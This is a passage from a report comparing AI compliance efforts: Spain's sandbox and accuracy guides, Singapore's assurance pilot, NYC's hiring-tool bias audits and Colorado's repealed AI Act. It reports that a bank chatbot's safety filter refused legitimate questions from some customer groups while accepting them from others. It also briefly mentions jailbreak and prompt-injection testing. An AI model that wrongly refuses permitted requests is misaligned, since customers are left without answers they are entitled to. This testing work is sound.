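Each company first diagnosed its own system with a set of spreadsheets, which AESIA's *Manual de checklist de guías de requisitos* (2025) explains. Each spreadsheet covers one of 12 requirements, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and the handling of serious incidents. For every recommended measure, the company records how difficult it would be to apply and chooses one of eight maturity levels. The spreadsheet then fills in an adaptation plan. For instance, if a credit-scoring firm already compares error rates between age groups but has never written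 the procedure down, the plan is to document the procedure. If the firm has both documented and applied it, the spreadsheet marks the adaptation as complete.

This is a convenient way to find gaps, but the spreadsheet records only whether a measure exists. A firm could find that its model wrongly rejects twice as many young applicants as older ones and still reach the level "documented and implemented". The firm also rates itself and may mark any measure as unnecessary for its system.

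A more promising part of the checklist lets companies propose their own measures. In the sandbox, the State Secretariat accepted or rejected each proposal, and was supposed to consult outside experts before rejecting one. These decisions are probably the closest any public body has come to ruling on what evidence would satisfy Articles 9 to 15. Other providers could learn a lot from them, particularly from the rejections, but the manual illustrates the process only with dummy entries.

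After the diagnosis, participants carried out their plans and went through a simulated conformity assessment. AESIA (2025) described a sandbox as a controlled environment for testing a system under real conditions, but its manual describes the Spanish one as "theoretical" and focused on training and advice. Participants therefore practised preparing for the law but did not necessarily test their systems on real users.

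*El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) describes the closing event on 12 June 2026, where the secretary of state awarded diplomas for the 11 systems that completed the programme. The announcement does not identify the twelfth system or explain why it dropped out. It also does not report how accurate any system was, how many requirements each one met at the beginning and the end, or what the work cost. The ministry called the sandbox a success, and it may well have been for the participants, but outsiders can't tell which requirements were hardest to meet.

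### What AESIA recommends as evidence of accuracy

The main public result is a set of 16 guides, published in December 2025 with the checklists and examples. Two are introductions, 13 cover specific duties, and the last is the checklist manual. The ministry drafted the guides before the sandbox began, then revised them with the participants, the experts and several potential supervisory authorities.

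AESIA's *Guía de precisión* (2025) covers the accuracy requirement in Article 15. AESIA advises providers to consider the system's intended purpose and the harms identified in the risk analysis when choosing a metric. One invented example is a system that estimates the probability that a complaint made at a police station is false. The main risk is that the police treat a genuine complaint as false.

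The provider in the example collects complaints in equal proportions from every territory in Spain and anonymises them with the same software. It then shuffles them and divides them into training, validation and test sets. To keep the sets separate, it gives each complaint an identifier calculated from its text (a hash). This catches exact duplicates, but changing a single word produces a different identifier. If someone files nearly the same complaint twice, one version could end up in the training set and the other in the test set, which would make the model look better than it is.

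The provider then measures accuracy with the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen false complaint a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means the model does no better than chance.

The AUC summarises performance across all possible cut-offs, so it does not show how many genuine complainants the police would doubt. If 5% of complaints are false, a model with an AUC of about 0.93 could, at one cut-off, flag 80% of the false complaints and 10% of the genuine ones, so about 70% of the people under suspicion would be telling the truth. In an annex to the same guide, AESIA recommends the precision-recall curve when one category is much rarer than the other. False complaints are presumably rare, so that curve would suit this system better than the AUC used in the example. The provider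 also includes a confusion matrix, which counts the right and wrong answers of each type, so an assessor could see the problem there.

The second example is a system that ranks employees for promotion. The provider uses discounted cumulative gain, which gives a higher score to rankings that place the most suitable people near the top. In its usual form, each person's suitability score is divided by log₂(i + 1), where i is their position in the ranking, and the results are added up. An employee with a suitability score of 3 therefore contributes 3 points in first place but only 1.5 in third. Assigning the suitability scores is the difficult part. If the provider takes them from past promotions, the system can score well by repeating the preferences of past managers.

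To compare versions of this system, the provider tests them on separate groups of employees from different occupational sectors. It then applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one version does consistently better than the other. With five sectors, the result can't be significant at the usual 5% level even if one version does better in all five, because one or the other would do so by chance 2 times in 32. A significant result is possible with six sectors, so a provider that follows the example needs to check that it has enough sectors before collecting its data. The test also shows only that one version is better, and both could still be too inaccurate to use.

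AESIA then recommends comparing the model with simpler ones and with public benchmarks. Its suggestions include MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and early language models such as GPT-1 and BERT. These were already old when the guide came out and would be an undemanding comparison for a new product, although AESIA tells providers to keep their benchmarks up to date.

The results go into a "model card", which supplements the technical documentation required by Annex IV. The card should include the metrics and the reasons for choosing them, any decision thresholds, the uncertainty of the results and differences in error between groups. AESIA acknowledges that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of the person who writes it until there is a standard format. AESIA also wants the customer's staff to have a screen showing accuracy over time and enough training to understand it.

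A provider that followed all this advice would have a much better file than one that reported a single percentage, but it would still have to choose its own minimum, because AESIA sets no required value for any of the metrics.

The guides are not binding, and following them gives a provider no presumption of conformity. AESIA's *Resources for using AI* (2025) presents them as practical recommendations until harmonised standards are available, and as a basis for the European Commission's own guidelines. AESIA expects a future standard, prEN 18229-2, to become the basis for assessing accuracy and robustness, so a provider may have to revise tests it designed with the guides. The December 2025 versions also predate the 2026 amendments, and AESIA promised to update them once the amendments were made.

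### Seventeen pairs in Singapore

Singapore began with applications that organisations were already using or preparing to use. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency that set up the foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms and published the main findings in May. Each pair had to decide what could go wrong in its application and how to measure it, with no legal definition of high risk to apply or statutory requirements to satisfy.

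One pair was Tookitaki, which sells anti-money-laundering software, and the testing firm Resaro. Tookitaki's application summarizes suspicious transactions for bank investigators. A general test of a language model's truthfulness would reveal little about this task, so Resaro had to check whether the summaries matched the underlying records. A wrong amount or a missing name might lead an investigator to close a case.

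In another pair, Changi General Hospital worked with the technology company SoftServe on an application that summarises medical reports and helps determine when a patient should have the next colonoscopy. The tests checked whether the extracted findings and the recommended interval were accurate. These need separate measures, because an application can copy every finding correctly and then apply the wrong rule. Recommending too long an interval is also a more serious error than recommending too short a one, because a late examination could allow a cancer to grow, while an unnecessarily early one causes inconvenience and some risk.

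The organisers concluded that the context should determine which risks to test. They also found that hardly anyone had suitable test data ready. Real records are often confidential and may contain few of the rare cases that matter most, so testers may have to write or generate cases themselves. Generated cases can cover unusual situations, but they are likely to have fewer abbreviations and contradictions than a real hospital report. The organisers also recommended testing the intermediate steps of an application as well as its final answer. In the colonoscopy example, this would show whether a wrong interval came from a misread report or a misapplied rule.

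The organisers also recommended using language models as judges, but with caution. People can't read tens of thousands of summaries, and simple rules miss errors of meaning, so testers often use a second model to check the summaries. This judge also makes mistakes, which can badly distort the result. Suppose that 4% of summaries contain an error, and that the judge flags 90% of the faulty summaries but also 5% of the correct ones. The measured error rate will then be 8.4%, more than twice the true figure.

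Testers can correct for this if people first mark a sample of the answers. If d is the share of faulty answers the judge catches and f is the share of correct answers it wrongly rejects, the true error rate is (reported rate − f)/(d − f). In the example, this is (0.084 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 4%. The correction works only if d and f are the same for the remaining answers as for the sample, so a judge calibrated on English summaries may need a new sample for Chinese ones.

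In July 2025 the organisers followed the pilot with a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It extended the work to AI agents and to risks such as data leaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the system reads. The organisers had also drafted a "starter kit" for testing applications based on language models, which covered four common risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of confidential data, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. With the kit, a small company doesn't have to design its first tests from scratch, but it still has to decide how many invented facts are acceptable for its own users.

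### How much the trials prove

Spain's sandbox gives some evidence that companies can work through the AI Act's requirements with a lot of help, and Singapore's pilot gives evidence that testers can measure important properties of real applications. Neither shows that the systems were good enough. In Singapore, for example, a tester could measure an error rate precisely even if that rate was too high.

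The participants were also unusual in that they had all volunteered, which suggests that they had staff to spare and were fairly confident about their products. Eleven of the 12 systems finished the Spanish programme with help from public consultants and 40 expert advisers, and a start-up without that help might find the same work much harder. The Singapore organisers published lessons and short case studies, but little about how well individual applications performed. Companies may have joined only because of this discretion, but it prevents others from learning from their failures.

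Neither trial had a comparison group, so participants' systems may have improved because of the programme or because their developers kept working on them. Spain could get some evidence by asking the unsuccessful applicants to complete the same checklists, though the comparison would be imperfect because the ministry did not choose participants at random.

Results from different trials would also be hard to combine. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) argues that if every company translates the law into tests in its own way, the results will be difficult to compare across companies, sectors and countries. It describes an engineer who responds to a demand for robustness with a benchmark and a threshold, and a lawyer who thinks about obligations and the state of the art, so that neither can easily check the other's work.

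If a Spanish authority reported an AUC of 0.93 for a system that detects false complaints, and an Italian authority reported that a rival system flags 10% of genuine complaints as false, nobody could tell from these figures which system is better. Translation can also make results ambiguous. The Spanish version of the AI Act translates "accuracy" as *precisión*, which in machine learning usually means the share of flagged cases that are correct. A Spanish report of 90% *precisión* could therefore refer to either accuracy or that share.

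Buscemi and colleagues propose organising the work in five stages: map the legal requirements to tests, assess the system, report the results, learn from them, and adapt the system or the rules. They illustrate these stages with two pilots. In the first, they tested a customer chatbot for bias at Banque Internationale à Luxembourg. Customer service staff helped expand the list of sensitive categories from seven to eleven and wrote more than a hundred test questions in English, French and German.

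The researchers found no openly discriminatory answers in thousands of test runs. But the chatbot's safety filter sometimes refused a question from one group of customers and accepted an equivalent question from another. The tests had not been designed to look for this. A bank that counted only offensive answers would have missed it, even though a customer who can't get an answer about a loan is worse off. The bank decided to reduce mistaken refusals.

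The second pilot was part of EUSAiR, an EU project that helps countries develop sandboxes. Covenance, an Italian start-up, had built an AI agent that helps companies assess data protection risks. The system was not high-risk, but Covenance asked for tests of accuracy and robustness anyway. Performance differed so much between English, Italian and French that a test in one language would have been misleading. The system was also initially vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which users word their requests to get around its restrictions. The researchers reported the jailbreaking results with and without the system's safety filters, which showed how much protection the filters added.

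These results also had limits. No data protection specialist took part in the tests, so the researchers assumed what the correct answers were. Covenance had to pay to run the model, which restricted the number of tests. If cost commonly restricts testing, results from small companies will be less certain than those from large ones, even in the same sandbox. The project's own lawyers played the part of the national authority, so the pilot doesn't show how a real regulator would have reacted.

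According to the paper, the pilots don't establish that the five stages improved the outcome, which would require a controlled comparison. The paper deliberately leaves the choice of tests and thresholds open, so two authorities could go through all five stages and still produce figures that nobody can compare. To prevent this, the authorities would at least have to agree on a few metrics for each type of system and report test data, sample sizes and failures in the same way.

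Financial regulators have used sandboxes for longer. A 2025 review by Allen of a decade of these programmes, cited by Buscemi and colleagues, found limited evidence that benefits to the participating firms led to better regulation. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that organisers should set their objectives in advance and keep negative results. The Spanish ministry did set objectives, including measuring the impact of the Act's duties, but its closing announcement contains no such measurement.

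### What a provider takes away

Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a provider that takes part in an official sandbox can ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The authority also writes an exit report on the activities, the results and what the participants learned. The provider may use both documents to help demonstrate compliance. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take them "positively into account" to speed up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent.

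An exit report is not a certificate and gives no presumption of conformity, so the provider still has to complete internal control or go to a notified body. The notified body might accept the sandbox's test results and skip some of its own tests, but it could also find that the provider has since retrained the model or that the sandbox tests covered too few people.

The more immediate benefit may be protection from fines. If a provider follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaches of the AI Act during the sandbox. The provider remains liable for any damage its experiments cause to others.

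It is unclear how much the Spanish diplomas would count in a later assessment. Spain ran its pilot under its own decree and closed it before 2 August 2026, when most of the AI Act's remaining provisions, including Article 57, were due to apply. The ministry's closing announcement mentions diplomas but no exit reports. Participants can still reuse their documentation and test results, which would probably persuade an assessor more than the diploma.

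Outsiders may not see many exit reports either. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, can read them only if the provider and the national authority both agree, and the same condition applies to publication. Providers have an obvious reason to agree when the report is favourable. Annual reports by the authorities could correct this bias if they included failed projects.

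Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes. Spain plans to open more, and a bill that its government approved in May 2026 would require authorities responsible for fundamental rights to take part in them. A country that waits until the deadline will open its sandbox only four months before the Annex III duties begin. The Spanish pilot took 14 months, so a provider that joined a sandbox when it opened in August 2027 and took as long would finish in the autumn of 2028, well after the deadline for assessing its system.

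## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

Since 5 July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare how often the tools favour applicants of each sex and race. All audits must use the same calculation, whereas participants in the Spanish and Singaporean trials could choose their own tests, so outsiders can't compare the trial results. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" result but leaves the measure to the provider. New York City set no minimum result, however, and it lets employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

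### Who needs an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion. Most employers rent these tools from software vendors, who have no duties under the law.

A tool is covered only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), this happens when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. For example, a tool is covered if its score gets 40% of the weight and two other criteria get 30% each, but the same tool is not covered if all three get equal weight and the score never overrules the other two.

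A covered employer may not use the tool unless an auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must be able to judge impartially and must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer may still choose and pay the auditor, as companies seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate do. The rule does not require the auditor to have any accreditation or qualification.

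The employer must publish a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website before it uses the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative procedure, but the employer need not offer one.

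### The impact ratio

The prescribed measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the impact ratio is 1.00 for men and 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, for women. The auditor calculates the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Asian women.

Some tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is then 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate, but the published ratio is still 1.00.

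The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. Rates of 30% and 20% give a ratio of 0.67 whether each group has 50 members or 5,000. With 50, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −7 to 27 percentage points, so chance could explain it. With 5,000, the interval is about 8 to 12 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

The department addressed part of this problem by allowing auditors to omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's size, its selection rate and the auditor's reasons for the omission, so readers can work out the missing ratio themselves.

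### No pass mark

An employer whose hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.67 complies with Local Law 144 as long as it publishes the figure. The department's example of a scoring audit includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the law would let an employer keep using that tool. Companies don't have to act when an audit finds bias, which a City of New York (2025) document lists as a limitation of the law.

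*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the reasoning behind this design, which is that job seekers can avoid employers with poor results, giving employers and vendors a reason to improve their tools. Other laws still prohibit discrimination. The city's Commission on Human Rights enforces the local laws, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal ones.

Federal agencies have long applied the four-fifths rule to the same calculation, generally treating a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The EEOC has called this merely a rule of thumb. A ratio of 0.67 would normally prompt further questions, but a ratio of 0.85 would not guarantee that a tool is lawful.

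The rule comes from the federal government's 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The law firm Jackson Lewis explains that under the Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must carry out a formal validation study to show that the procedure is related to the job. Local Law 144 adopts the adverse impact calculation but does not require the validation study.

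### Reading the city's model audit

The department's rule includes an example audit of a tool that screens CVs and schedules interviews. The vendor supplies past data from several employers. The tool selected 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.98. Among racial groups, the lowest ratio is 0.84, for Black applicants. A reader would probably conclude that the tool treats everyone similarly.

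One impact ratio in the combined categories is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. The tool selected seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. This group makes up less than 1% of the data, so an auditor could have left out the only ratio below the threshold.

The largest gap is the 250 applicants, mentioned in a note under the tables, whose sex or race is unknown. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) devised a way to estimate how much such a gap could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* further applicants are unclassified, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Both limits assume that all the unclassified applicants belong to the group. The lower limit also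 assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all.

Applying this method to the city's example, with the other groups' rates unchanged, gives these results:

| Group | Known applicants | Published ratio | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,181 | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| Asian applicants | 616 | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.23 |
| Black applicants | 390 | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 |
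| Native American or Alaska Native applicants | 41 | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 |

These are extreme cases, since the 250 unclassified applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Even so, the table shows that the audit is fairly informative about women and almost useless for the smallest group. The employer knows how many of the 250 it selected, and publishing that number would narrow the ranges, but the rule doesn't require it.

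Pooling data across employers can also hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine select 30 of each, and the tenth selects 30 men and 15 women. The tenth employer's ratio of female to male selection rates is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 0.95. The tenth employer may publish the pooled figure as long as it gave its data to the auditor.

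### What employers have published

Gerchick and colleagues collected every published audit they could find up to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contained 116 audits by 11 auditing firms. Three of the firms (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports.

About three quarters of the reports used historical data, as the law normally requires. Another 16% used test data. The rule allows this when an employer has too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but it does not define that phrase. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so their audits did not test the hiring tool at all.

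JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools made by the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some of the same underlying results. Pooling results this way may be lawful, but an applicant to JetBlue can't tell how much of the evidence concerns JetBlue.

In 83% of the audits, sex or race was missing for some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date of first use, which employers have to publish. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

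The results were less uniformly favourable than in earlier research. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always for race or for a combination of race and sex. Wright and colleagues had earlier found only nine such ratios among 386. Much of the difference arises because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios, of which a full audit contains 23. If each ratio had the same chance of falling below 0.8 as in the earlier sample, independently of the others, about 42% of full audits would include at least one.

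### Null compliance

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. After checks and emails to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or restaurants.

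The evidence doesn't show that the roughly 95% of these employers with no visible audit were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use a covered tool at all, or might use one but have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its staff rely more on other criteria. It might still be looking for an auditor, have hidden the report deep in its website, or have received a bad result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell a breach from a lawful exemption.

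Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied an audit, and the third said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Nobody outside the companies can check these answers, though they may all be honest. The AI Act at least makes providers document and register claims of exemption.

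Several auditors interviewed for a companion study, which Wright and colleagues cite, said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Some thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below the four-fifths threshold, though auditors see only the companies that hire them. Selective publication may explain why the published results looked so good in 2023.

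Withholding a bad audit can also be cheaper than publishing it. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. Lawyers might therefore advise an employer to risk the fine, particularly if they expect the city not to check.

Employers had some reason to be confused at first. The department postponed enforcement, revised its draft rules, and then issued answers to frequently asked questions two business days before enforcement began, according to Ray, Sislak and Freedberg in *NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Guidance on AI Regulations*. Audits were also hard to find, and the city had no central register of them. Wright and colleagues found 14 employers' reports within the first month, while Fleischer-Black,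 in *NYC AI Audit Law*, reported five companies' published results about ten weeks after enforcement began.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

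The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. One company can have several problems, and the Comptroller called them only potential, so the finding doesn't mean that 17 companies broke the law. Both teams read the same documents, so null compliance can't explain the difference. According to the Comptroller, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

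The department relied mainly on complaints, and the system for receiving them worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Applicants also have to know that an employer used a covered tool before they can complain about it, and an employer that gives no notice keeps that information from them.

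The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff across its divisions and adopt written procedures. It said it would interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The demonstrations could be the most useful change, because inspectors could see how much weight recruiters give to a score. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Stronger enforcement would also bring more work to bias auditors such as DCI.

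### Changes in 2026

The department now has more capacity to enforce the law. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, and a new division for research and data analysis under Commissioner Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine outlined a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech shortly before a City Council hearing on AI in October. It is less clear how much of this effort is directed at Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under it when they published their study in 2025.

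City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. Illinois has gone further than New York City in regulating outcomes. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the state's human rights law has, since 1 January, prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice.

New York City took its measure of bias from the EEOC's guidelines on unequal outcomes. On 9 June the Justice Department issued an opinion that these guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for practices with an unjustified adverse impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. The EEOC has since asked the White House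 to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Local Law 144 doesn't depend on the four-fifths rule, because the city's own rule contains the formula. But the law takes its racial and sex categories from the EEO-1 form, on which employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. In July the EEOC voted to scrap the form and opened a period for public comment. Morrissette (2026) protested the vote in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*. On 8 December the EEOC voted to end the reporting requirement, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026). The city's rule defines a category as one that employers are "required" to report, so the department would be wise to write the categories into the rule.

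### What a fixed measure gains and loses

The main advantage is that the results are comparable, so Gerchick and colleagues could combine those from 11 auditing firms in one data set. The calculation is also inexpensive because an auditor needs only the number of applicants and selections in each group, and no access to the model. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to automate the required tests at their auditing company. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they also reported problems with data reliability, the groups covered and the metrics, and hoped that other cities would learn from these problems.

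The city gave too little guidance for even this simple formula. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1.00 by definition, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for example when the group with the highest selection rate was very small. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city also left open how auditors get access to a tool and how to interpret the evidence. An employer may exclude certain periods from its historical data if it discloses the choice, so it could pick a favourable year.

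More seriously, selection rates don't measure mistakes. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 30 in each group are well qualified. The tool selects 30 men, of whom 27 are qualified, and 30 women, of whom 12 are qualified. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, although the tool has rejected 10% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women. Choosing applicants at random would also produce a ratio close to 1.00 in a large sample.

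Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central question about any hiring test is whether it measures what the job requires. Federal law permits a test with unequal results if it is job-related and no alternative would discriminate less. A low impact ratio is therefore a good reason to ask for evidence that the tool predicts job performance, but Local Law 144 does not require that evidence.

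The audits also leave out age and disability. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. That software could have had excellent ratios for sex and race in a Local Law 144 bias audit. Adding age would be fairly easy, since employers could often estimate it from a CV. Adding disability would be harder, because applicants have good reasons not to disclose it and disabilities differ greatly in how they affect performance on a test.

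Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. Employers could then no longer publish evidence of possible discrimination without having to change anything. But a minimum would also give them another reason to hide bad results or deny that they use a covered tool, and in small groups one applicant's result could determine whether the tool passes. It would be better to require a validation study for tools that fall below the minimum than to ban them automatically.

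A common measure would do little good unless the city also clarified which hiring tools the law covers. Wright and colleagues would include any system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register each audit with the enforcement agency before they use the tool. If a European regulator adopted a common measure, it could use the EU database to help find providers that had not reported their results.

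## Laws in Colorado, Texas and South Korea that rely on frameworks and guidelines

New York City prescribes the calculation for its bias audits. Legislators in Colorado and Texas instead referred companies to voluntary risk management frameworks written by others, and legislators in South Korea referred them to government guidelines. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the most ambitious of the three laws, never took effect.

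### Colorado's repealed act

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, it was to take effect in February 2026, a date the state later moved to 30 June. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the act in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and contains no defence based on a framework. No company has therefore used Colorado's framework defence, but it was the most detailed attempt to give a voluntary AI framework legal force.

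Colorado's original law, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. American courts have long judged reasonable care by asking what a careful company would have done in the same position.

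Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, tell people about its use and offer an appeal against adverse decisions. A deployer that did so gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. If the attorney general sued, the state would have had to show that the deployer had still failed to take such care.

The wording of Colorado's presumption was slightly circular. A deployer was presumed to have used reasonable care if it "complied with this section", but the same section contained the duty of reasonable care. Read literally, this required a company to prove that it had been careful before a court would presume that it had been. The legislature presumably meant the presumption to depend only on the section's specific duties, and a company could prove with documents that it had met those.

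Frameworks came into the presumption indirectly. The deployer's risk management programme had to be reasonable in light of one of the following:

- the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency
- ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems
- another recognised framework at least as strict as the act
- a framework that the attorney general designated

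The company's size, the nature of its systems and the sensitivity of its data also mattered. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the impact assessment if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data.

### Finding the fault first

The act also contained an affirmative defence, which could defeat a claim even if the violation occurred. To use it, a company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation and that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework. It had to have discovered the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), or an internal review.

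If an employer in Denver found in its yearly review that its hiring tool was unlawfully rejecting applicants over 50, it had to tell the attorney general within 90 days, which meant handing over evidence against itself. The defence reduced this risk because the employer could replace the tool, invite the rejected applicants to reapply, and argue that its review had worked as intended.

The defence would have been harder to use if a rejected applicant had complained first, because the act counted feedback from "deployers or users" and a job applicant is probably neither. The act also did not define "cures". Correcting the tool protects future applicants, but someone else may already have the job the rejected applicant wanted.

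The legislature named the NIST framework "or" ISO/IEC 42001 as a guide for the risk management programme, but wrote "and" in the defence. An employer that had followed only NIST might therefore have had an adequate programme but no defence. It could have argued that the NIST framework counted as "another" recognised framework under the defence, but "another" normally refers to something not already on the list.

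The presumption and the defence applied only in lawsuits brought by the attorney general, who alone could enforce the act. Neither would have applied if an applicant had sued under ordinary discrimination law.

### What following the NIST framework means

NIST published its framework in January 2023 for organisations that develop or use AI. It lists 72 outcomes under four functions. "Govern" concerns the organisation as a whole, while the other three apply mainly to particular systems. The Denver employer could have used records like these to show that it followed the framework:

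| Function | What the organisation does | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and makes people accountable for AI risks | An AI policy, a list of systems in use, training records, and the name of the person who can stop the hiring tool |
| Map | Establishes what the tool is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | A statement of its purpose, a list of possible harms, and the level of risk the employer accepts |
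| Measure | Tests the tool and tracks its risks | Dated results by age, sex and race, the reasons for choosing each metric, and a note of risks nobody could measure |
| Manage | Decides which risks to deal with, acts on them and monitors the results | The decision to use the tool, with reasons, a list of remaining risks, an incident log, and a plan for switching the tool off |

These records would be useful evidence, but it is hard to say when they would be enough to show compliance. NIST does not certify anyone, and it wrote the framework as voluntary guidance that lets organisations choose the outcomes that suit them. An employer that selected 30 of the 72 outcomes would have used the framework as NIST intended.

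The most workable reading is probably one that requires more than some action under each heading but fewer than all 72 outcomes. Requiring all 72 would have been stricter than the framework itself, while accepting any company that had done something under each heading would have made the defence very easy to establish. NIST suggests that organisations write a "profile" of the outcomes they are aiming for and compare it with what they do now. A court could have asked whether the employer's choice of outcomes was sensible for a hiring tool, and whether dated records showed that it had carried out its plan.

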